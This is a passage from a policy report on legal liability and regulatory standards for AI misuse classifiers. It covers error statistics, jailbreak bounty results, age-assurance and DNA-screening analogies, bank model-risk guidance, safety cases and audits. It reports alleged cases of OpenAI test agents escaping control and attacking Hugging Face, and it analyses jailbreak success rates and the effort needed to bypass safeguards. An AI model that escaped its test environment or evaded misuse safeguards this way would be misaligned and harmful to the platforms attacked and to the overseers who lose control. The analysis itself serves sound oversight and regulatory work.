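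Some plaintiffs also use product liability law, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if the company was careful. In practice, a design defect claim often depends on a similar comparison of risks and benefits. Once a plaintiff in California shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer that had never measured its false negatives would have trouble proving that.

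Recent suits against OpenAI use several of these theories, though they concern harmful conversations more than weapons or hacking. A California complaint alleges that ChatGPT worsened a man's delusions and helped him plan violence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*). The complaint claims negligence, design defect and failure to warn, and seeks a court order for new safeguards. Florida's suit of June 1, 2026 claims negligence and strict liability, among other things, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation under state law, according to PPC Land (2026). No court appears to have decided yet whether a misuse classifier met the standard of reasonable care.

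### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents carried out during testing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days in July. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

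The state alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during training and experiments, so the case isn't about a user who got past a misuse classifier. Developers often have good reason to do this, because safeguards can hide a model's weaknesses during tests, as they would have for the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. If the allegations are right, OpenAI's mistake was to remove the safeguards without making sure that the other protections, the isolated test environment and the monitoring, would work.

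The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. OpenAI objects to being singled out. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

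California relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law instead of negligence. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, and a court can order the defendant to end it. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices. Neither claim requires the state to identify one injured person and trace the injury to one failed safeguard, so causation is less of an obstacle than in a negligence case.

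The size of any penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each per defendant, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a violation, and a million misled users would then mean $2.5 billion per defendant.

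Four days earlier, four non-profit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges a wider pattern of autonomous cyberattacks and other losses of control, and asks for court orders instead of damages. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show they lost money or property, which could be a serious obstacle for groups that no AI agent attacked.

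### When a claim about a classifier creates liability

Much of California's case concerns what OpenAI told the public. The state alleges that the company promised robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators. The public count and the count given to investigators might use different definitions, but OpenAI would then have to explain the difference. Florida's Attorney General similarly accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

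The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is also investigating. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation that either company broke the law.

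Under the FTC's policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 the agency applied these rules to Workado, which sold a classifier for detecting AI-written text. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised 98 per cent accuracy when independent testing had found 53 per cent on general content. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence.

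A misuse classifier's figures could cause the same problem. Anthropic's 99 per cent figure covers one known technique, so an advertisement that presented it as "blocks 99 per cent of cyberattacks" would be false. A sales page could also mislead by truthfully reporting that the bounty on Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system produced no universal jailbreak, while omitting that experts outside the programme found one, which a cautious customer would want to know.

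The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even if a company made no false claim. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In 2023 the agency brought an unfairness claim against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, alleging that its facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters and that the company hadn't tested its accuracy. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. False positives can therefore create liability too, although a refused chatbot request usually does far less harm than a public accusation of theft.

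SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest recall figure that later proves too high should therefore be exempt if the developer tested properly and described the test accurately. The exemption would be much harder to claim if the developer kept publishing the figure after its own testers had found a jailbreak that made the figure obsolete.

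## What error rate could a regulator accept?

To limit a misuse classifier's errors, a regulator would first have to choose which errors to count. The same classifier can look excellent or poor depending on whether the regulator counts harmful requests it misses, users it wrongly blocks or attackers who succeed. The regulator would also need a test of whether a developer had met the limit, but no practical test can show this for the rarest harms.

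### What each number means in law

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier has 95 per cent recall and wrongly blocks 0.05 per cent of harmless conversations. Both rates are plausible, since OpenAI's monitor had about 95 per cent recall in biology and Anthropic's production classifier refused about 0.05 per cent of real traffic, but they come from different systems.

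The classifier catches 95 of the service's 100 harmful conversations and misses 5. It also blocks about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 95 ÷ 5,095, or 1.9 per cent. Each of these numbers matters to a different legal question.

| Result | Legal question |
|---|---|
| 5 harmful conversations missed | How many violations occurred under strict liability, if the answers contained something the law prohibits releasing? |
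| 95% recall | Was the programme reasonably designed, or did the developer take reasonable care? |
| 5,000 harmless conversations blocked | How burdensome is the safeguard, and is it unfair to consumers? |
| 1.9% precision | Is a flag enough to ban a user, report them or show "knowledge"? |

The low precision partly helps the developer. Under US export rules, awareness of a high probability can count as knowledge, but a flag here means only about a 1 in 50 chance of harm, so a flag alone may not count. The low precision also makes a single flag a poor reason to ban someone or call the police.

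Wrongly blocking 5,000 conversations may still be reasonable. If each block costs the user $2 in lost time, as in the earlier negligence example, the total is $10,000, or about $105 for each harmful conversation stopped. If even one in a thousand of those harmful conversations would have led to a serious injury, that works out to about $105,000 per injury prevented, which is cheap.

Nobody knows the base rate of harmful conversations with much confidence. If it were 1 in 10,000, 16 per cent of flags would be correct, but at 1 in a million only 0.2 per cent would be. In the original example, a rule that required half of all flags to be correct would force the developer to cut its false-positive rate more than fiftyfold. A legal minimum for precision would therefore mostly favour services where a larger share of conversations is harmful.

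Misses are much harder to count than false positives. A developer can estimate its classifier's precision by reading a few thousand blocked conversations. But the 5 misses are among almost 10 million conversations that the classifier allowed, so reviewers would have to read about 2 million to find one on average. At a minute each, that would take one full-time reader about 16 years. In practice, the developer has to estimate recall on a test set.

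### What a test can prove

Suppose a tester picks *n* harmful requests independently and at random, and the classifier catches them all. Its true miss rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so:

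p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who runs 300 tests without a miss can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a miss.

The same reasoning applies when the classifier misses some requests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that recall is at least 95 per cent, a developer could miss no more than 4 requests out of 200, a measured recall of 98 per cent. With 1,000 requests it could miss 38. A law that required "95 per cent recall" would have to specify whether that is the measured figure or the lower confidence bound. Otherwise a developer could improve its odds of passing by using a small test set, on which a classifier that falls short is more likely to reach 95 per cent by luck.

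Cunningham and colleagues asked paid attackers to find one strategy that worked on most of eight weapons questions, and their red-team results are also uncertain because the counts are small. The next table gives each count with an exact 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate. The interval contains every rate at which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low.

| System | Successful attacks | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
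|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The exchange classifier's measured rate is less than half that of the 2025 design, but the upper ends of their intervals are the same. Fifteen attacks succeeded across the two systems, and the exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries. If both systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of the 15 successes about 25 per cent of the time, so chance could easily explain the gap.

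The evidence is stronger for the newer designs as a group, which allowed 8 successful attacks in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the 2025 design, a result this good or better would occur about 4 or 5 per cent of the time. But this calculation does not account for the changes the team made between rounds.

More fundamentally, these intervals treat every query as an independent trial, even though a thousand queries may be parts of one long attempt. The counts also mix units, because a "success" is a strategy that works on several questions, while the total is the number of individual queries.

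People are probably closer to independent trials than queries are. Suppose 20 attackers send 10,000 queries each and all fail. The rule of three gives a success rate of at most 1 in 67,000 per query, but the upper bound per attacker is 14 per cent, so perhaps one in seven similar attackers could still succeed. Even that bound applies only to people with the same skills, tools and motivation as the 20 tested.

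### Persistent attackers and shared jailbreaks

A rate per request also hides what happens when someone keeps trying. If a classifier misses 1 per cent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

If a classifier catches 99 per cent of misuse attempts and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts gets through is over 99 per cent. The developer would need a miss rate of about 1 in 2,000 to keep that chance to 5 per cent over 100 attempts, and showing such a rate with 95 per cent confidence would take almost 6,000 independent tests without a miss. So 99 per cent recall is a much weaker standard than it sounds unless the developer also limits how often people can try.

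The formula overstates the risk if the classifier recognises a topic reliably and blocks the same person all day, but understates it if attackers learn from being refused.

Once somebody posts a working jailbreak, anyone who uses it has a close to 100 per cent chance of success until the developer blocks it. If 40 people a day use it, a developer that blocks it in two days allows about 80 successes, while one that takes a month allows about 1,200. Both could report 99 per cent recall throughout, because their test sets wouldn't contain the new jailbreak.

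### Measuring effort, harm and repair

One alternative is to measure how much work a bypass takes. Clymer and colleagues describe a scheme in which each red-team member gets a curve relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled. The developer then combines the curves to estimate how much effort a real attacker would need. The red team should on average be more competent than the attackers the developer is worried about, so that the estimate errs on the safe side.

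Their scheme concerns a "novice" with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The one successful attack on Anthropic's production classifier took 30 hours to find, which is a real obstacle but might not stop someone that committed. An attack that got all eight questions answered despite the exchange classifier took 100 hours, while successful attacks on the later two-stage version took 33 hours on average.

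These times are as uncertain as the counts. Even assuming every hour of testing was equally likely to produce a success, one success in 1,736 hours is compatible with an average rate anywhere from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours. A legal minimum of "100 hours" would also need to specify the tester's skill and tools, since an expert with automated tools may need far fewer hours than a novice.

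Money could be a better unit because it covers both labour and computing. The developer in Clymer's example watches black markets and buys a jailbreak if its price falls below what a novice might pay. But a regulator would have to look at the cheapest known bypass. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on A100 chips, or about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. British government testers often found universal jailbreaks within hours, so that figure may greatly overstate the cost of an attack.

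A regulator could also measure how much of a harmful project an attacker can finish. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This matters most for projects with many steps, where the same recall can leave an attacker with very different chances of success. Suppose a project needs ten answers and the classifier has 80 per cent recall, so each request has a 20 per cent chance of getting through. If the chances are independent and the attacker gets one try at each, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 1 in 10 million. If a single jailbreak works either on all ten requests or on none, the chance is 20 per cent.

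Misses also differ in severity. If a serious miss counts as much as 100 minor ones, a classifier with two serious misses scores 200 and one with ten minor misses scores 10, so the first is worse despite its higher recall. The result depends largely on the weights, so a developer shouldn't choose its own. The draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks could supply some weights, but only if governments accepted its assumption that a jailbreak is harmless when weaker models can do what it enables.

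Time to repair is probably the easiest of these measures to verify, because the developer logs when it receives a report and when it changes the classifier. Clymer's hypothetical developer retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. But repair time is counted only from when somebody notices the problem, so a repair deadline by itself would reward a developer for not looking for problems.

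These measures are most useful where the law judges the quality of the whole safeguard instead of each answer.

### Facial age estimation

British law already accepts a statistical classifier as a way to control access. The Online Safety Act requires services that publish pornography to use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025) explains that the aim is for children to be "not normally able" to encounter the material, and the word "normally" leaves room for some errors.

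Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, lists facial age estimation among the methods that can meet this standard. Software estimates a user's age from their face. According to RPC's *Online Safety*, Ofcom found that this and matching a face to photo identification were the two most common methods in use.

Whichever method a service chooses, Ofcom expects it to meet four criteria:

- technical accuracy, meaning how well it determines age in laboratory tests;
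- robustness, meaning how well it works in actual use, where the lighting may be poor or a child may hold up a photograph of an adult;
- reliability, meaning that its results are reproducible and rest on trustworthy evidence;
- fairness, meaning that it avoids or minimises bias and discriminatory outcomes.

The guidance lists suitable measures of accuracy, including true-positive and false-positive rates, but sets no minimum score. It deals with uncertainty near the age limit through a "challenge age", and anyone who appears younger than that has to pass a second, more accurate check. For example, if tests show a significant risk that the software will overestimate a 17-year-old's age by seven years, the service could set the challenge age at 25.

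The band between 18 and 25 works much like Anthropic's safety margin, except that an adult who falls within it can usually gain access by showing a passport. Yoti, which sells age-estimation software, told Ofcom that a challenge age of 23 would let through fewer than 0.5 per cent of 15- to 17-year-olds, and that 25 would let through fewer than 0.2 per cent. The higher age sends more young adults to a second check. Someone else told Ofcom that a challenge age of 33 would seriously inconvenience adults and could encourage them to get round the checks.

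Several organisations wanted Ofcom to set a number. Ofcom's *Age Assurance and Children’s Access* (2025) records their proposals:

| Organisation | Proposed standard |
|---|---|
| NSPCC, a children's charity | 95% of under-18s correctly identified |
| Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body | Over 95% of under-18s and over 99% of under-16s kept out |
| Age Check Certification Scheme, a testing body | 99% classification accuracy |
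| Barnardo's, a children's charity | 99.91% true-positive rate |

Of every 1,000 children who tried, 50 would get through under the 95 per cent proposal, but only about one would under the 99.91 per cent proposal.

Ofcom declined to set a threshold because it had little independent evidence on how well the methods performed, and testers had no consistent way to compare them. Results for facial age estimation varied with image quality, sex, skin tone and expression, so the same product could score differently in two tests. Ofcom also worried that an early threshold would exclude methods that were improving quickly. It said it might later add indicative benchmarks for technical accuracy, but that one number could not cover all four criteria.

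Ofcom can penalise missing precautions even though it sets no required score. It fined an operator of pornographic websites more than £1 million for age checks without liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, according to Biometric Update's *Age verification without liveness nets Belize porn site operator £1M Ofcom fine*. For the most serious breaches, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to its *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act*.

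Age checks have had mixed results so far. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted over 69 million checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025. Even a 1 per cent error rate would have produced over 690,000 wrong results. Some services had left out liveness detection or a challenge age. Ofcom also had "serious doubts" about some systems that infer age from a user's behaviour, and thought they might have missed large numbers of children. Behavioural inference is the age-check method most like a misuse classifier, because both judge people by what they do on the service.

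The government plans to bar under-16s from certain social media services in 2027. To prepare, it requested Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), which was published in October. Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* lists facial age estimation, banking checks, digital identity and photo ID as the four methods Ofcom found suitable. Ofcom used the same four criteria as before, according to VPNLab.io's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), and its chief executive said to expect that "motivated children will seek to bypass the restrictions". About 150,000 people aged 16 or 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence, so some may have trouble proving they are old enough.

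A regulator can therefore accept a fallible classifier without setting a maximum error rate. But age is an easier problem than misuse. A birth certificate can show whether the software was right, whereas no document shows what someone meant to do with exploit code. Children are also a sizeable share of the population, so flags are right far more often than in the example of 10 million conversations. And a child who gets past an age check is mostly the one at risk, while a single missed request about a pathogen could contribute to the deaths of many other people, which makes "not normally" a harder standard to defend.

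Ofcom's guidance also covers general-purpose AI tools that can generate pornography. A provider can try to keep such a tool outside these age-check duties by preventing it from generating pornography. Ofcom suggests content classifiers, keyword blockers, removing pornography from the training data, and red-teaming to test the safeguards. It gives no error rate for those classifiers either.

### Screening DNA orders

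DNA synthesis is closer to the harms that AI developers worry about most. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a close match, staff check what the sequence does and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. A malicious customer can disguise a sequence or split an order among several companies, much as an attacker might spread a project over several chatbot accounts.

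The US government's 2024 *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* applied only to recipients of federal research funding, and required them to buy from companies that screened their orders. It specified the length of DNA that a company must be able to check, which was 200 nucleotides (the units of a DNA sequence) at first and 50 from October 2026, but it set no maximum share of dangerous orders that a company could miss. In May 2025 a presidential order directed officials to revise or replace the framework.

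An inspector can easily check a design requirement like this, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that the screening works. In 2024 a team led by MIT's Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies had shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The team placed real orders, which tested the whole process, including the customer check. A regulator could test an AI developer in a similar way by sending disguised requests from ordinary accounts, without telling the developer which ones.

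Screening software also has to keep up with new kinds of disguise. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used AI protein-design tools to rewrite the sequences of known toxins, and found that existing software missed many of the new versions. After the vendors updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to still work. That figure covers only one kind of attack, which the vendors had prepared for.

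DNA synthesis companies can tolerate many more false alarms than chatbots, which have to answer within seconds. An order takes days to make, so staff can question the customer before shipping it.

### Should the law set a number?

The best argument for a numerical standard is that a developer could check before release whether it complied. Anthropic had no such standard in June 2026. Griffiths (2026), in *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott*, drew a similar lesson from Ofcom's first year of enforcing the Online Safety Act, writing that "clarity in the law facilitates successful compliance and enforcement". He was mainly asking the government to specify which services its new rules would cover, so the remark supports clear rules in general more than a particular accuracy score.

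A numerical limit on errors could also protect careful companies from competition. Stricter classifiers annoy users, and a developer that blocks less may win customers from one that blocks more. The Age Verification Providers Association and two campaign groups warned Ofcom that the lack of an acceptable error rate or a measure of outcomes would lead to a "race to the bottom" in age checks. The association's members sell age checks, so it has a commercial interest in strict rules, but the argument is sound. A common standard would also make it harder for a government to single out one company.

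Developers could game the test by adding easy requests. Suppose a classifier catches only half of 100 difficult requests. If its developer adds 900 blatant ones and it catches them all, recall rises to 95 per cent even though the classifier hasn't changed. A regulator could prevent this by writing its own test set and keeping it secret. It would then have to replace the requests regularly, because developers would learn something about them from each round of testing. Developers would also have trouble challenging a result if they couldn't see the requests, so an independent reviewer might need to check disputed results.

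Benchmarks also go out of date. Ofcom feared this about age checks, and misuse classifiers probably change faster, since a new jailbreak can make last month's score irrelevant. A regulator could put the test procedure in law and update the test requests and required score more often. Retesting after every major change would also help. New attacks could still appear between tests, so developers would need a duty to fix problems they learn about in the meantime.

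Rare catastrophes pose the hardest problem. Society might reasonably want less than a one-in-a-million chance that a request leads to mass casualties. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million independent trials without a failure, and attackers' attempts aren't independent. An average recall figure can also hide a weakness in the category that matters most. Defenders of numerical standards can fairly reply that a vaguer standard doesn't remove this uncertainty, since an official who decides that a safeguard is "reasonably designed" knows no more about the true catastrophe rate than one who reads a test score. A numerical standard is dangerous mainly if the law treats meeting it as proof of safety and lets the developer stop looking for failures.

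A regulator that sets a minimum recall also needs to limit the false positive rate among the biologists and security researchers whom a classifier is most likely to block.

Responding to Ofcom's consultation, the Online Safety Act Network suggested a compromise in which Ofcom would set a minimum score for each criterion, but a service that fell short would not automatically be in breach. Ofcom could examine the service's written records to decide whether the service had used its best efforts. Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements* suggests that Ofcom may be moving towards measurable performance data and certification.

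This approach suits misuse classifiers better than either a strict pass mark or no number at all. For a dangerous field such as biology, a regulator might start an inquiry if a developer failed any of these illustrative tests:

- The classifier misses no more than 38 of 1,000 harmful requests from a secret set, which shows at least 95 per cent recall with 95 per cent confidence.
- It blocks no more than 2 per cent of legitimate requests from working specialists.
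- Skilled outside testers need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak.
- The developer repairs a confirmed universal jailbreak within two days.

A developer that failed one would have to explain why, fix the problem or restrict access. Meeting all four would not excuse it for ignoring a known weakness.

Current systems would probably fail some of these tests. In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra's safeguards caught 82.9 per cent of harmful biology requests and refused 4.7 per cent of benign ones. They would miss the first two targets if the regulator's questions were about as hard. A regulator that wanted developers to meet both targets soon would probably have to let them serve vetted specialists separately.

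## What documents and audits would show that a classifier works?

A developer that missed one of those targets would have to explain why to the regulator, mostly in writing. US bank regulators already judge statistical models this way, by reading a bank's account of how it built, tested and monitored them. They replaced their main guidance on the subject in April 2026.

### How bank regulators judge a statistical model

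The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is joint advice from three federal bank regulators. It replaces SR 11-7, which banks had followed since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A misuse classifier that produces a score fits that definition fairly well.

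The guidance applies only to banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank ran a misuse classifier, the guidance would probably cover a linear probe, which only produces a score, but not a language model prompted to label requests.

The guidance also has little force of its own. The agencies write that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, though the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says only that non-compliance "alone" will not. A footnote in SR 26-2 adds that supervisors may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, so a bank could ignore the guidance without consequence until then.

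A memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes what the agencies dropped from their 2011 guidance. That guidance called for reviewing each model at least once a year and suggested linking reviewers' pay to the quality of their work. The revised guidance, SR 26-2, sets no review interval and covers independence much more briefly. The agencies also planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

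The guidance is more useful to an AI developer as a method than as law. It centers on validation, which checks that a model performs as expected and that its users know its limits. A bank generally validates a model before first using it. If the bank needs the model sooner, it should tell users about the model's limitations and consider extra controls, such as restricting its use. Validation has three parts, some of which suit misuse classifiers better than others.

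Conceptual soundness is the easiest to apply. Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. For a misuse classifier, they would read the policy and the training examples and ask whether the design could work in principle. A good reviewer of Anthropic's 2025 design might have asked what would happen if a request looked harmless to one classifier and the answer looked harmless to the other. SR 26-2 also tells banks to consider weaknesses that several models share. Such weaknesses led OpenAI's prompt and answer checks to miss many of the same cases.

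Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what later happened, mostly does not work for misuse classifiers. A bank that predicts which borrowers will default finds out within a few years whether it was right. If a classifier lets through a question about a pathogen, the developer will usually never know whether the user was a student, lost interest or was planning an attack. When it blocks a request, nobody learns what the user would have done with the answer.

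Developers see some outcomes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers only the cases Anthropic found, but such cases would still be valuable evidence if the developer recorded whether the classifier had flagged each one.

Suppose investigators learn of 20 harmful projects from outside tips, and the classifier had already flagged 12 of them. That suggests it catches about 60 per cent of such projects. If it has flagged 60 harmful projects in all, there were probably about 100. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by tagging some fish and counting how many tagged ones turn up in the next catch. The estimate assumes that projects the classifier flags are no more or less likely than others to attract a tip.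 If careless attackers are more likely both to trigger the classifier and to attract a tip, it catches fewer than 60 per cent of harmful projects.

The third part, ongoing monitoring, checks whether a model still works as products, customers and conditions change. For a classifier, the first check should be whether it is running, since its accuracy makes no difference to conversations it doesn't screen. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap in screening lasted eleven months. Anthropic disclosed it in August in its *Risk Report* (2026). A daily count of conversations without a classifier score would probably have revealed the problem within days.

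Even a small gap in coverage lowers recall for the whole service. If 3 per cent of traffic bypasses a classifier with 95 per cent recall, the service catches about 92 per cent of harmful requests, assuming they are spread evenly across all traffic. If attackers discover the unfiltered route, the service catches far fewer.

SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have the standing to make the organisation change a model. A developer's red-teamer who can break a classifier but can't delay its release doesn't have that standing. The U.S. Bank employee who validated the software he or she managed wasn't independent enough.

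### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Clymer and colleagues deal with the missing outcomes by estimating harm instead of waiting to observe it. They set the result out as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Their hypothetical developer builds it in four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the main ways to cause one kind of harm. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see them.
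2. A paid red team tries to get the requests answered, which gives the effort curves described in the previous section.
3. An "uplift model" converts that effort into an estimate of risk.
4. The developer keeps testing after release. If the estimate rises towards the limit, it has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

The uplift model starts from a simple product:

yearly risk = *a* × *D* × *P*

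Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, and *P* is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. That chance depends on how long attackers keep going. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, then:

*P* = ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

In the model, safeguards only delay an attacker. An attacker who makes *Q* requests a week needs *r*/*Q* weeks for *r* requests. If getting past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) more weeks, the attacker reaches the same chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) weeks. The uplift is the yearly risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the yearly risk with no assistant.

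In an invented example, 20 people a year attempt an attack, and anyone who persists long enough has a 5 per cent chance of success.

| Situation | Time needed | Attackers who persist that long | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 40 weeks | 2% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 weeks | 40% | 0.40 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 30 weeks | 5% | 0.05 |

With safeguards, the assistant adds 0.03 successful attacks a year, or about one every 33 years. It would add roughly one every two and a half years without them.

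The result depends heavily on how many attackers would persist for 30 weeks. If 15 per cent would, rather than 5 per cent, the assistant would add about one attack every eight years. Nobody has good data on this. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and the evidence they list for several of the most important claims is "expert assessment". A regulator should ask for the result under several plausible assumptions, and treat a case that passes under only one of them as unproven.

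Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month repair period arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With the example inputs, risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. But the month begins when the developer identifies the rising risk. If attackers share a jailbreak privately for ten weeks and the repair takes another month, they can use it for more than three months. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak attracts no additional attackers, which seems optimistic once someone has posted it publicly.

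The argument also holds only if the red team is better at evading safeguards than the attackers are. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human bounty entry in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of biological weapons classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. A safety case based on the bounties alone would have overstated how much effort a well-equipped attacker needed. Few novices have such a tool today, but a developer that has one should include the tool's results in the effort curves.

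The model fits cybersecurity less well than biology. Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker needs at least two weeks and many requests to cause large-scale harm. They accept that the case is hard to make where a few requests are enough, and they leave fast-moving threats for future work. An attacker who gets working exploit code for a common mail server could use it the same day, before a monthly response began. Cyberattacks also take so many forms that no set of requests can represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or look especially innocent, on the assumption that a classifier that stops those will stop the rest, but the developer would have to show that this assumption holds.

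The case demands the least evidence for its claim that the safeguards will stay in place. It relies on the developer's own procedures and the lack of any outsider likely to remove the safeguards. Anthropic's contractor chats show why that isn't enough, since the gap in coverage was inside the company. A better case would include automatic proof of coverage, such as a daily record of which products and user groups the classifier had scored.

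The example follows five steps that the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2025 as principles for evaluating safeguards. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the institute, so the example illustrates the principles more than it tests them independently. The table compares the steps with the bank guidance.

| Step in the UK principles | What the hypothetical developer does | Nearest part of SR 26-2 |
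|---|---|---|
| State what the safeguards must prevent | Names a type of attacker, a route to harm and a risk limit | Statement of the model's purpose |
| Describe the safeguards | Lists classifiers, bans, identity checks and a bounty | Conceptual soundness |
| Gather evidence, including after release (two steps) | Runs the red team, the uplift model and continuous tests | Outcomes analysis and monitoring |
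| Argue that the evidence is enough | Writes the safety case | No close equivalent |

The last row is the main thing a developer would add to a bank-style file, because a bank can keep thorough records of a model without having to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The principles don't depend on Clymer's formula, so a developer that distrusts the numbers could follow the same steps with a more qualitative argument.

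### Proposals for frontier AI audits

A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in reaching a favorable conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with secure access to confidential information verify developers' safety claims. It defines four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

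| Level | Typical length | What the auditor relies on | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through an API, some interviews and the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months | Internal documents, sampled logs, interviews and repeated tests | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any concern | Several million dollars a year |
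| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections, meant to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second level soon for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

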